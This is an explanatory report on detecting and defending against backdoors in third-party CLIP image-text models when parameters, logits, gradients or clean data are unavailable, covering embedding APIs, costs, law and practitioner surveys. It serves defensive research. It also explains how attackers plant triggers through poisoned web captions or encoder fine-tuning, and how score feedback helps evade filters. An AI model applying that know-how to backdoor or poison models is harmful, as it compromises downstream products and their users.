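# Defending third-party CLIP models against backdoors without parameters, logits, gradients or clean data

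## CLIP, backdoors and the levels of access a defender can have

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of machine-learning models that place images and short texts in a shared numerical space, with a photograph close to a sentence that describes it. OpenAI released the first versions in 2021. Developers now build CLIP into image search, content filters and chatbots that accept pictures. Few train it themselves, and most either download a copy that someone else trained or send images to a company's server and receive the results.

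A third-party model may contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The model works normally except when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose. Researchers have proposed many ways to find or disable backdoors in CLIP, but most need at least one of four things: the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), gradients (which show how an output would change if a parameter or a pixel changed slightly), logits (the raw scores of the classes, before conversion to probabilities), or data known to be clean. Someone using a third-party model may lack some of these. Which ones are missing, and how much that limits the defence, depends on how CLIP arrives at an answer.

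### Two encoders and one space

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of commonly 512 numbers, and the text encoder turns a text into a list of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) trained both encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs to adjust the encoders, aiming to raise the similarity between each image and its own caption and lower it for the roughly one billion wrong pairings in the batch.

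CLIP measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. One computes it by scaling both embeddings to unit length, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

This is enough to classify images without any labelled examples, a procedure called zero-shot classification. A user who wants to sort traffic signs writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a stop sign", and passes the sentences through the text encoder. A new image goes through the image encoder, and the predicted class is the one whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the image. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues classified 76.2% of images correctly, which matched an older network trained on 1.28 million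 labelled ImageNet pictures. They describe the text encoder as a generator of classifier weights, because it runs once for a given list of classes and the user can reuse the stored output for every later image.

Zero-shot use needs both encoders, but many users keep only the image encoder. They pass their own labelled images through it and train a small classifier on the embeddings (a linear probe, if the classifier is a single linear layer).

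### How a backdoor gets in

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor with little effort. The trigger was a checkerboard square 16 pixels wide, covering less than 1% of the image. The attacker pastes it onto a few hundred unrelated pictures and gives each one a caption about the target class, such as basketball. The attacker then posts the pairs on the web, where people gathering training data pick them up. Because the square is the only thing these pictures have in common, the image encoder learns to map any image containing it towards the embeddings of texts about basketball.

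The attacker has to vary the captions. With a single caption, training could reduce its error by moving that caption's embedding towards the images, without corrupting the image encoder. Moving the embeddings of hundreds of different captions is harder than moving that of one visual pattern, so varied captions lead training to corrupt the image encoder, as the attacker intends.

With 300 such pairs among 3 million (0.01%), Carlini and Terzis got the model to put triggered images in the target class about half the time. Two random pictures with the trigger had an average similarity of 0.78, against about 0.1 for ordinary pictures, and accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall by a statistically significant amount. When they cut the training set from 3 million pairs to as few as 50,000 and kept the 300 poisoned ones, the attack's strength hardly changed. The number of poisoned pairs seems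 to matter more than their share, so a larger data set may not dilute the attack.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) repeated the attack at the same poisoning rate of 0.01%, and it succeeded 100% of the time. The paper's captions followed the kind of template used in zero-shot classification, which may explain the difference. However, its model classified only 17.0% of ImageNet correctly. Training CLIP from scratch is expensive, so experiments with poisoned training data tend to use models far weaker than the ones people download. Size alone probably offers no protection, since larger models were easier to backdoor within the small range of sizes that Carlini and Terzis tested.

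An attacker can also add a backdoor to a finished model. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, fine-tuned the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP so that images with the trigger would get nearly the same embedding as a reference image of the target class (such as a photograph of a truck from the internet), while other images would keep their original embeddings. Zero-shot and trained classifiers built on the altered encoder both put more than 99% of triggered images in the target class and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images.

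### How the fault travels

In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, the backdoor came from the embeddings, and nobody tampered with the trained classifiers or their labelled data. The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes the backdoor as a change in the embeddings' positions relative to each other, not merely in a classifier's decision boundary. Anything a developer computes from the embeddings is therefore based on distorted positions.

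Larger systems are exposed in the same way. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) points out that the developers of LLaVA and MiniGPT, two widely used families of models that answer questions about images, take a pretrained image encoder and freeze it, leaving its parameters unchanged while they train the rest of the model. A backdoor in one encoder can therefore carry over to many products whose makers are unaware of it.

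A backdoor in an encoder does not always carry over to every use of that encoder. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor can work in zero-shot classification and fail against a linear probe on the same encoder, and they left the reason open. Liu and Zhang tested whether two attacks that work through poisoned captions moved triggered pictures towards one specific target picture. The average similarity rose by at most about 0.03. A caption specifies an image's topic but not its colours or layout, so an attacker who wants a chatbot to describe a particular false scene has to alter the encoder directly. A defender who tests only zero-shot classification can therefore misjudge the danger in another use of the same encoder.

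### The usual measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's target. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of untriggered images that it classifies correctly. Both are needed to judge a defence, because one that blanked out every image would reduce the ASR to chance but make the model useless. Jia and colleagues use "clean accuracy" only for the untouched model and call the same measure "backdoored accuracy" for the attacked one. Others, including Huang and colleagues, use "clean accuracy" for both.

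An ASR also needs a baseline, because a model without a backdoor puts some triggered images in the target class by accident. Jia and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP assigned 1.96% of triggered traffic-sign images to the target class before the attack and 99.82% after it. On photographs of house-number digits, the ASR after the attack was 100%, but the untouched model had already put 53.55% of the triggered images in the target class. That model classified only 11.73% of the digit images correctly, barely better than guessing among ten digits. The digit result is therefore much weaker evidence of a successful backdoor than the traffic-sign result, despite its higher ASR.

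Some defences only flag suspicious images. Researchers mostly evaluate these by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC measures only the ranking, so the user still has to choose a threshold for flagging images, and that choice can determine whether the detector is usable. If one image in 10,000 carries a trigger, a threshold that catches every triggered image but also flags 1% of clean ones produces about 100 false alarms for every real attack.

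### Six levels of access

A defender's options depend on what the supplier provides. The table lists the levels of access roughly from most to least. "Not supplied" under clean data means that the user has to find clean data elsewhere.

| What the user has | Parameters | Gradients | Logits | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and training data | yes | yes | yes | missing, unless somebody has vetted the training data |
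| Parameters alone | yes | yes | yes | not supplied |
| Embeddings from both encoders | missing | missing | the user can compute them | not supplied |
| Image embeddings alone | missing | missing | missing for zero-shot use | not supplied |
| Class scores | missing | missing | yes, or their equivalent | not supplied |
| Top label alone | missing | missing | missing | not supplied |

A company that trains its own CLIP on web data has the parameters and the training data, but not necessarily clean data. Huang and colleagues assume a defender in this position, who controls every step of training but does not know which pairs are poisoned, how many there are or what the trigger looks like.

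Someone who downloads a trained model usually gets only its parameters. With these, the user can run the full model, read any logit and compute gradients, either with respect to the parameters to retrain the model or with respect to the pixels to search for a hidden trigger. The user does not have the training pairs and therefore cannot check them for poisoned examples.

"Black-box" usually means that the defender has no access to the model's parameters, but it doesn't specify what the defender can see. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a defender who doesn't know the architecture or the attack but can send images and texts to the two encoders and get both kinds of embedding back. A service that returns only a label is also a black box, but it gives the defender less information, and almost no method that works in one setting works unchanged in the other.

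A user who receives only image embeddings has no text embeddings to compare them with, and so cannot compute zero-shot logits. There are two partial workarounds. If the supplier has disclosed which public version of CLIP the service runs, the user may be able to download the matching text encoder. This would work even with an image encoder altered by the method of Jia and colleagues, which leaves the text encoder unchanged. Otherwise, the user can train a small classifier on the embeddings and use its logits, but this requires labelled images.

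An interface that returns class scores hides the embeddings but supplies logits or something close to them. If the scores are probabilities, their logarithms differ from the logits by a constant for each image, although rounding the scores or returning only the top few classes loses some information. The user is also limited to the supplier's list of classes and cannot try new texts. The order in the table is not a strict ranking, because a user with class scores lacks the embeddings but has logits, which a user with only image embeddings does not have. At the lowest level of access, the supplier returns only the top label, and all four resources are absent unless the user brings clean images.

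### Embeddings contain the logits

The entry "the user can compute them" follows from the way CLIP works. Let u be the embedding of an image and v₁, v₂ and so on the embeddings of the class sentences, all scaled to length one. The logit of class j is

logit(j) = s × (u · vⱼ)

where u · vⱼ is the cosine similarity and s is a single number that the model learned in training and applies to every image and every text. The pseudocode that Radford and colleagues published contains this line almost word for word, and they capped s at 100 to keep training stable. A user who receives u and vⱼ can carry out the multiplication at home. At worst s is unknown, and then the user knows the logits up to a constant factor, which affects neither the order of the classes nor the relative size of the gaps between them.

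CLIP turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all classes. The sum cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, so the odds between two classes are e raised to the difference of their logits.

Scaling can turn a small gap in similarity into near certainty. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 with "a photo of a cat", then with s = 100 the logits are 30 and 25. The difference is 5, so the odds in favour of the dog are e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1.

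If s had been about 14, the value at which Radford and colleagues started training, the same similarities would have given odds of about 2 to 1. A wrong guess at s therefore distorts the model's apparent confidence but does not change its top prediction. A detector that relies on confidence needs the right value, or a threshold tuned to the guessed one, while a detector that compares similarities directly does not need s. A defender with a published checkpoint rarely has to guess, because s is one of the parameters in the file.

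Embeddings cannot be recovered from logits. Ten logits measure a 512-number embedding along only ten directions, so a trigger could shift the embedding at right angles to all ten without changing the scores. Embeddings therefore contain more information than logits, but they do not provide the gradients that matter most. The user can work out how a logit depends on the embedding, but needs the encoder's parameters to trace the calculation back and find how the embedding depends on the pixels.

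*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) lists logits among the things practitioners often lack, along with parameters, gradients and clean validation data. Its defence, CLIPGuard, scores a region of an image partly by how far the similarity between the image and a set of texts drops when the region is removed. Those similarities are logits divided by s, so CLIPGuard works "without logits" only in the narrower sense that it doesn't need the scores of a separately trained classifier. Lacking logits limits a defender only when the supplier also withholds the text embeddings and the class scores.

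### A downloaded file and a remote service

Papers on restricted access often group third-party models with APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another), although the two have little in common except that neither is trusted. Niu and colleagues write of "third-party models or APIs", and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy likewise mention unverified pretrained modules alongside restricted interfaces.

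A user who downloads an unverified checkpoint, the file that holds a model's parameters, does not know its history. Jia and colleagues name two possible attackers: the provider that trained the encoder, and a third party that takes a clean encoder, plants a backdoor and republishes it, for example on the code-sharing site GitHub. In both cases the user has the parameters and can compute gradients and logits. The user may still prefer a defence that treats the model as a black box, because they lack hardware or expertise or because retraining might damage a model that works. These are good reasons, but the user still has access to the parameters, so a paper that justifies a black-box defence by the danger of unverified downloads has not shown that the defender lacks such access.

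A user who reaches a model through a remote interface has no access to its parameters, and so cannot retrain it, switch off parts of it or look inside. The user can only alter images before sending them, study the outputs, and reject inputs or outputs that look wrong. The owner of a product with a sealed encoder that shows only its final output, such as a camera with built-in recognition, is in much the same position, even though the parameters are stored on the device.

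### What clean data is for

"Clean data" is the least precise of the four resources, because defences use it for different jobs and the jobs make very different demands.

Retraining is the most demanding defense. To repair a CLIP model by further training, the user needs its parameters and a sizeable, trigger-free set of captioned images. If 300 pairs can plant a backdoor during training from scratch, a contaminated repair set might preserve an existing one.

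Other methods need a smaller collection of reference images to show how the model behaves on ordinary inputs. Neural Cleanse, for instance, looks for a small pattern that would push many images into one class, and it needs images to test candidate patterns on. Jia and colleagues supplied it with the test images of the classification task. The reference images should resemble those the system will receive in use, but they don't need captions.

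The least demanding task is setting a threshold, the score beyond which a detector treats an image as suspicious. Huang and colleagues suggest using the mean and standard deviation of the scores, or discarding a fixed percentage of the data. A user who wants to know the false-alarm rate needs some images that are very probably untriggered, but these don't need labels or captions. With 500 of the user's own photographs, a threshold that flags the five most suspicious gives a false-alarm rate of roughly 1% on similar pictures. Unchecked images also work if triggers are rare among them, though an attacker who can add many images to the sample could shift the threshold.

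A user of a remote service can therefore seldom get enough clean data for retraining, and has no access to the model's parameters anyway, but can nearly always get enough to set a threshold. The difference between these two uses of clean data also matters for defences whose inventors say they need none. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's CLIPGuard needs no retraining set, but its threshold for suspicious regions depends on the data set, and somebody has to choose that value by looking at similar images.

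## What model hubs and commercial interfaces let a user see

The case for a defence like CLIPGuard starts from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's claim, made without a citation, that practitioners often have no access to a model's parameters, gradients or logits, or to clean validation data. They then describe CLIP being used as an unverified component or behind a restricted interface, citing a 2020 review of backdoor attacks and countermeasures and a 2023 paper that proposes a black-box defence. Neither is clearly a study of how companies deploy CLIP.

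Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy write in their abstract that the assumptions of earlier defences rarely hold in "realistic black-box deployments". This is nearly true by definition, because a black-box deployment is one the user cannot see inside. The important question is how many deployments are black boxes.

The paper's threat model covers four settings in which an attacker might have poisoned a model: public or community fine-tuned checkpoints, outsourced training, training on data gathered from the web, and closed-source or API-based services. Only the closed service reliably hides the parameters. With outsourced training, the contract determines whether the customer receives the model file or only a connection to the model.

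Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also point out that CLIP usually serves as a frozen encoder in larger systems, and write that defenders in such systems lack access to parameters and gradients. This doesn't follow, because a developer who froze an encoder can unfreeze it. In their experiments, they planted backdoors in a CLIP model and then ran their defence without using its parameters. This is a sensible way to test a black-box defence, but it doesn't show how often users lack access to a model's parameters.

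### Downloaded checkpoints

OpenAI published the parameters of its CLIP models and code for running them under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. It did not release the training pairs or its training code. OpenAI's model card for CLIP describes every deployed use, commercial or not, as out of scope, but this advice is not a condition of the licence.

OpenCLIP, an open-source project that reproduces CLIP, also publishes its training code. Many of its models were trained on lists of image links and captions assembled by LAION, a German non-profit. A user can read the captions and download the images whose links still work. Google released the parameters of SigLIP, a CLIP-type model with a different training objective, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but kept the training images private.

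Users of these models therefore have parameters, logits and gradients, and lack only clean data. Anyone can inspect LAION's lists, but the largest contain billions of links, too many to check by hand, and whoever controls a linked address can replace the image there.

There seems to be no count of how many CLIP users download the model file and how many call a service. The best available evidence concerns models in general. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe, all hosted on Hugging Face, the dominant site for sharing models. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project. The names appeared in more than 21,000 places across over 5,000 code repositories. One sentiment classifier, flagged because its file format can run hidden code on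 loading, accounted for 594 references in 449 repositories.

Developers often build downloaded models into their software, even models with a public warning. The study can't show the ratio of downloads to remote calls, because it covered only models from a hub, and a model's name in a repository doesn't prove that a product uses it. The flagged threats include code that runs when the file loads and hidden changes to a network's architecture, but a poisoned CLIP encoder can have an ordinary architecture and a harmless file format.

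Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in how 1,156 source files used the flagged models. They found no code in any of the patterns that verified where a model came from. These developers had the parameters and apparently didn't examine them, so lack of access was not the main obstacle, at least in this group.

### What embedding services return

Users of commercial embedding services cannot see the model's parameters, but they do receive its embeddings. Google Cloud's *Get multimodal embeddings* lists two models, multimodalembedding@001 and the newer gemini-embedding-2. Image and text embeddings have the same length and share the same space, so a customer can compare them directly, as with CLIP. According to Google Cloud's *Multimodal embeddings API*, a response can contain a text embedding, an image embedding, embeddings of video segments and an identifier for the deployed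 model, but it contains no class scores or labels.

Amazon's service is similar. In *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings*, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) lists embeddings as the model's only output for text, images, audio and video. In AWS's *Amazon Titan Multimodal Embeddings G1*, sample code for an older model returns an embedding and some technical information about the request. Amazon also resells Embed 3, a text and image model from the Canadian company Cohere, through its Bedrock platform.

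| Service | Price | Rate limit | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google multimodalembedding@001 | $0.0001 per image | 120 to 600 requests a minute, depending on region | April 1, 2027 |
| Google gemini-embedding-2 | about $0.00012 per image | set by a separate quota; at most 6 images per request | no date listed |
| Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings | about $0.00006 per image, according to a reseller | varies by account | no earlier than 12 months after launch |
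| Cohere Embed 3 on Amazon Bedrock | $7.12 an hour for reserved capacity | depends on the capacity reserved | no earlier than 12 months after launch |

All four give the customer embeddings of both images and texts, but not parameters or gradients. The customer can therefore compute the logits up to the constant factor s.

The missing factor affects how the scores can be used. Google Cloud warns that the product of two embeddings is not a calibrated probability and that its typical values may differ from one use to another. It advises against using a fixed threshold to measure quality and recommends ranking the results instead, or applying a sigmoid function (which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1) for classification. A defender who copies a detection threshold from a research paper would have the same problem, so they have to set the threshold using their own images, sent through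 the same service for the same purpose.

Some interface details also restrict what a defence can do. Google's older model resizes every image to 512 × 512 pixels. A trigger 16 pixels wide in a 2,048 × 2,048 photograph would shrink to 4 pixels before reaching the encoder, which might disable the backdoor. Tests on small images could therefore give different results from tests on the large photographs that the product handles, so the test images should match those photographs in size.

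The same model cuts texts off after 32 tokens, or about 32 words. A detector that compares an image with long descriptions of each class would lose the end of every description without an error message. The newer gemini-embedding-2 avoids this problem with a limit of 8,192 tokens. In Google's example, however, it produces a single embedding for an image and a word sent together as parts of one input. To measure the similarity between an image and a text, a user has to send them separately.

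Customers can also request shorter embeddings. The older Google model returns up to 1,408 numbers and the newer one up to 3,072, and either can return as few as 128. Shorter embeddings save storage and time but are somewhat less accurate. A defender should probably request the full length, since a shorter embedding could leave out part of a trigger's effect.

It isn't clear how quickly a customer can get an answer from Amazon's model. In *Announcing Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* (2025), AWS promised both a synchronous interface, which answers while the customer's program waits, and an asynchronous one for large files. On its model page, however, AWS marks only the asynchronous interface as supported. That interface writes results to a storage folder for later collection, which would suit checking an archive but would be awkward for a defence that has to see one answer before deciding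 what to send next.

### Prices, limits and changes of model

Google Cloud charges $0.0001 per image for multimodalembedding, or $100 per million images. Its gemini-embedding-2 costs $0.45 per million image tokens, and each image counts as 258 tokens, so an image costs about $0.00012. Customers who can wait for a batch to finish pay half. The figure for Amazon's Nova is less certain than the others because it comes from a reseller's price list, Future AGI's *Amazon Nova 2 Multimodal Embeddings v1.0*, from May 2026.

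AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists Cohere's Embed 3 at $7.12 an hour, or $6.41 with a six-month commitment. At Google's price of $0.0001 per image, $7.12 would pay for 71,200 images. Reserved capacity is therefore expensive for occasional use, but extra queries are free until the capacity runs out, which could suit a defence that sends many altered copies of each image.

Sending 500 of one's own photographs to Google's older model to set a threshold costs five cents. Defences that query the service repeatedly for every incoming image cost more. If a defence sends 64 altered copies along with the original, each image costs $0.0065 instead of $0.0001, and a million images cost $6,500 instead of $100.

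The rate limit may be a bigger problem than the price. Google's older model accepts one image per request, so those 65 queries take about half a minute at 120 requests a minute and 6.5 seconds at 600. That rules out most live uses unless Google grants a customer's request for a higher quota. Amazon's limits are harder to predict because AWS adjusts an account's default quotas according to region, payment history and fraudulent use, among other things. It also considers requests for an increase.

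A defence tuned to one model also has to keep working after the provider replaces that model. Google Cloud's *model versions* lists April 1, 2027 as the retirement date for multimodalembedding@001, released in February 2024. Google announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, blocks new access one month before that date, and rejects all requests after it. A customer who moves to the newer model has to recompute every stored embedding and reset every threshold, because the two models' embeddings don't share a space.

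For models launched before September 7, 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* guarantees at least 12 months on Bedrock. Nova came out in October 2025, so its guaranteed year is ending now. AWS's *模型生命周期*, a Chinese edition of the same policy, adds that AWS notifies customers when a model enters "legacy" status and then keeps it running for at least six months. New customers can't use a legacy model, and existing ones may lose access if they leave it idle for long. For later models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* refers customers to each model's card for the notice period.

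These rules cover retirement. To also detect silent changes, a customer can send the same few dozen images every day and compare the embeddings with stored copies, which costs less than a cent a day at Google's prices. The comparison should allow for tiny differences, since the same model can produce slightly different numbers on different hardware. This would show that something had changed, but not whether the new version was safe.

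### Why providers withhold outputs

A provider's main reason to limit what customers see is that richer outputs make a model easier to copy. The simplest example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each of 512 input numbers by a weight, then adds the products and a constant, so it has 513 unknowns. A customer who sees the exact score can send 513 suitably chosen inputs and solve the resulting equations to get a perfect copy. If the interface shows only "yes" or "no", each answer reveals only which side of the boundary the input lies on, and the customer needs far more queries to approximate the boundary.

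Nobody can solve for an image encoder's parameters this way, because the encoder isn't linear and has many millions of parameters. Someone who wants a copy would instead send it a large number of images, record the outputs and train a new network to reproduce them. A single label from a list of 1,000 carries at most log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits of information. An embedding from Google's older model contains 1,408 numbers, each recorded to several digits, so each image gives the new network far more to learn from.

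Scores can also help people evade a content filter. Someone can change a forbidden image slightly, see whether its score improves, and repeat. If the filter returns only "allowed" or "blocked", they get no sign of progress until an image gets through.

A company that sells embeddings can't withhold them to protect its model from being copied, because they are the product. At Google's price, a million images with their embeddings, enough to begin training an imitation, would cost $100. A company that sells a finished filter or classifier can easily hide its scores, because most customers need only the decision. The harshest restriction, where users see only the top label, is therefore more likely in finished products than in embedding services. CLIPGuard is meant to protect users with restricted access, but it can't run on a product that returns only the top label, because it needs embeddings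 from both encoders.

Embedding providers have to rely on their terms of service instead. The standard customer terms of both Google Cloud and AWS have long forbidden reverse engineering. These terms mainly concern deriving a service's source code, and it is unclear whether they cover a customer who sends thousands of altered images to look for a backdoor. To the provider, that traffic could look like an attempt to copy the model, so it would be safer for a customer to get written permission before running such tests.

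### Parameters that are hard to use

Between the open checkpoint and the remote service lie cases where the parameters exist within reach but are of little use to the defender.

A phone app or a camera may contain an encoder in compiled form. The compiler merges steps of the calculation and often rounds the parameters to save space. The compiled encoder can usually only compute outputs from images, so to compute gradients, the owner first has to rebuild the model in a format that training software can handle. If the parameters are also encrypted, they are readable only while the program runs, or only inside protected hardware.

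These obstacles can sometimes be overcome. Nguyen and colleagues describe DeepPayload, an attack that injects backdoors into models already deployed on mobile devices. If an attacker can alter a deployed model, its owner can in principle inspect it too, given enough skill and the legal right. Encryption might prevent both, protecting the model from tampering but also making a backdoor planted before encryption harder to find.

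CLIP may also be part of a vendor's product, such as a moderation tool whose customers see only whether an image is allowed. These customers have the least access of anyone, but the vendor may have downloaded a public checkpoint and have every parameter. The vendor could then use any white-box method, and insisting that it do so would usually be more effective for the customer than building a black-box defence around the product.

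Computing power is less of an obstacle to retraining the smaller CLIP models than some teams that have the model file say. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran all their experiments on one desktop computer with an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. They used it to fine-tune CLIP's image encoder, which is how they planted the backdoors. Their defence, CLIPGuard, also needs the card to run a large image-segmentation model and, for high-resolution images, the image generator Stable Diffusion. A team that can run CLIPGuard as they did therefore has the hardware to fine-tune a CLIP model of that size, though larger models or repair sets would need more.

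A better reason is that few product teams have the experience to choose retraining data and settings that remove a backdoor. They also can't tell whether the retraining worked, because they can measure the model's accuracy on clean images but can't measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger.

### What contracts and law can add

A contract can sometimes give a user access that the interface does not, and the European Union's AI Act will require such a contract in some cases. The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used for recruitment, biometric identification or the safety of critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data ("data poisoning") and on "pre-trained components used in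 training" ("model poisoning").

A CLIP encoder fits that description well when a company trains its own classifier on top of it. If the company uses CLIP for zero-shot classification and trains nothing, the fit is less clear. But the same article also covers inputs designed to make a model err, which include images with a trigger.

The duty falls on the provider of the high-risk system, typically the company that develops it and puts it on the market. That company may depend on a supplier that gives it only embeddings. Article 25 requires the provider and the supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply.

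This gives the provider a strong bargaining position but no automatic right to the parameters. The agreement has to cover only what is necessary given the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 25 also preserves the supplier's trade secrets and intellectual property. A supplier could argue that a report on its own white-box tests is enough. That argument is stronger if black-box defences work well enough for the provider to comply without the parameters, so a paper that claims near-perfect black-box protection may weaken the case for demanding access.

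Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines reserve that category mainly for large models that generate text, speech, images or video. CLIP only produces embeddings, so an openly licensed CLIP model would probably be exempt. Its users already have the parameters, but they don't know how the publisher collected and checked the training data, and the exemption would leave them no right under Article 25 to ask.

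None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed areas of use and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary image search in an online shop isn't high-risk, so even after those dates its operator will have to negotiate without being able to rely on the Act.

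Such an operator can still ask for things that take the supplier little effort. The supplier could name the public checkpoint behind its service, if there is one, so that the operator can download and examine it. It could also permit security tests that its standard terms might forbid, or let an independent auditor inspect the parameters under a confidentiality agreement.

Publishers can digitally sign the models that users download, which Nguyen and colleagues mention as a possible countermeasure. A signature proves who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, so it would expose a tampered copy that a third party republished under the original name. It would not help if the publisher had unknowingly trained on poisoned data, because the signature on the backdoored model would be genuine.

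An audit applies only to the version the auditor examined, so a customer who pays for one should also have the supplier promise to keep running that version or to announce a replacement early enough for a new audit.

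## How practitioners check third-party models, and what has been found in them

Few customers can negotiate an audit, so most have to rely on their own checks. Two surveys give some idea of how practitioners use third-party models and how closely they examine them.

### What practitioners reported in 2023

Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). They recruited respondents through personal contacts, LinkedIn, Twitter and Slack groups, did not pay them, and asked each to describe a single project. About three-quarters of the respondents' employers were headquartered in North America or Europe.

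Of respondents, 48.1% said they fine-tuned third-party models and 24.3% that they used none. Most of the others used such models unchanged, used them only during development, or skipped the question. Fine-tuning normally requires the parameters, although some companies offer it as a remote service. Roughly half of the respondents therefore probably had white-box access to a third-party model, which is evidence against the idea that users rarely see the parameters.

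The survey can't show how many users lack that access, because Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT. Those people are the most likely to have only a remote interface.

In the same survey, 75.5% of respondents said third parties had no access to the parameters of the respondents' own models, and 7.7% said the parameters were public. These figures don't measure respondents' access to models from elsewhere. They suggest that companies seldom release the parameters of models they build, so someone who buys a finished product probably won't get them. Even this is uncertain, because Grosse and colleagues grouped a company's clients with its employees rather than with third parties.

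The answers about how many outputs a third party could obtain from a respondent's model over its lifetime matter more for black-box defences. The paper lists 36.5% of respondents as allowing none, although the lowest option on the form was "fewer than 10". About 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, a similar share set no limit, and about 13% chose something in between. With a limit of fewer than 100, a defence that sends 65 queries per image could not check a second image. Time is also limited, since 35.8% of respondents needed results in real time.

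There are no figures on logits. Grosse and colleagues planned to ask whether products hide their confidence scores, but dropped the question after trial runs because it was too specific for a sample that included people whose models don't classify things.

In the survey, only 18% of respondents said that more than half of their training data came from public sources, or that they didn't know the share. Grosse and colleagues infer that defences might be able to rely on a high share of clean data, though this may be a poor design choice for security. If their inference is right, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's premise that practitioners often have no clean validation data is too pessimistic.

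The inference assumes that private data is clean, but private collections can contain triggered images from careless suppliers or customer uploads. It also covers all kinds of data, not only images. More than half of the respondents worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 numbers, while a typical CLIP model takes a 224 × 224 pixel image, or about 150,000 numbers. A company with plenty of clean sales records may have no suitable photographs, though it would need only a few hundred to set a threshold.

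All these figures come from people describing their own projects, and nobody checked their answers. Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about 6%, but that assumes a random sample rather than people recruited through contacts and online groups. The figures are also three years old.

### What developers check before they adopt a model

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, asked more directly about checks, but only for language models. In April and May 2026 they surveyed 50 producers, who had published models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, whose public code on GitHub loads models from there. Most of the consumers could presumably have inspected the parameters, since their programs load the models themselves. The survey therefore gives some idea of how often people with access to a model's parameters use that access.

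When choosing a model, 40.3% of consumers rated its size as critical, 37.5% its documentation and 34.7% its licence. The list of ten criteria did not include security. In a separate question about the three biggest risks of reusing a model, 18.9% of consumers chose security vulnerabilities in the model's parameters or code, and 42.1% chose performance that falls short of the published claims.

The survey also asked how respondents verify a base model, meaning the earlier model from which somebody derived the one they are using.

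| Way of verifying the base model | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Information on the platform, such as tags and model cards | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Academic publications | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| Reputation of the organisation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of the parameters | 24.0% | 14.7% |

Only the manual audit involves examining the model itself. An audit could mean anything from listing the network's layers to searching for a trigger, so 14.7% probably overestimates how many consumers would have a chance of noticing a backdoor. Another 11.6% said they did no verification.

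Some consumers wrote that they run small experiments when a model's documentation is incomplete. These tests can show that the model is slow or inaccurate, but they are unlikely to expose a backdoor because the tester doesn't know the trigger.

Only 31.4% of the consumers surveyed and 27.9% of the producers had traced a model's lineage further back than its immediate parent. Among consumers, 45.3% named undocumented base models as an obstacle, and 42.1% complained that the information was scattered across several sites. Producers partly confirmed the lack of documentation, with only 22.0% saying they fully documented more than 80% of the models they released. Most blamed a lack of time.

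A warning about one model may also apply to models derived from it. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 models fine-tuned from ones that a security database had flagged, and more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face that referred to flagged models. A record of a model's lineage would alert developers who don't know that it descends from a flagged one, but it wouldn't show whether a backdoor in the parent had survived the fine-tuning.

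Ajibode and colleagues got replies from about 7% of the producers and 5% of the consumers they contacted, and people who had had trouble with a model may have been more likely to reply. Developers may also overstate how careful they are. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign in actual code that developers checked a model's origin, although they could have done so by hand before writing the code.

Nobody has shown that these habits carry over to CLIP. People who use a CLIP model fine-tuned by a stranger are in much the same position as the consumers in the survey, but those who get the original model directly from OpenAI have little lineage to trace.

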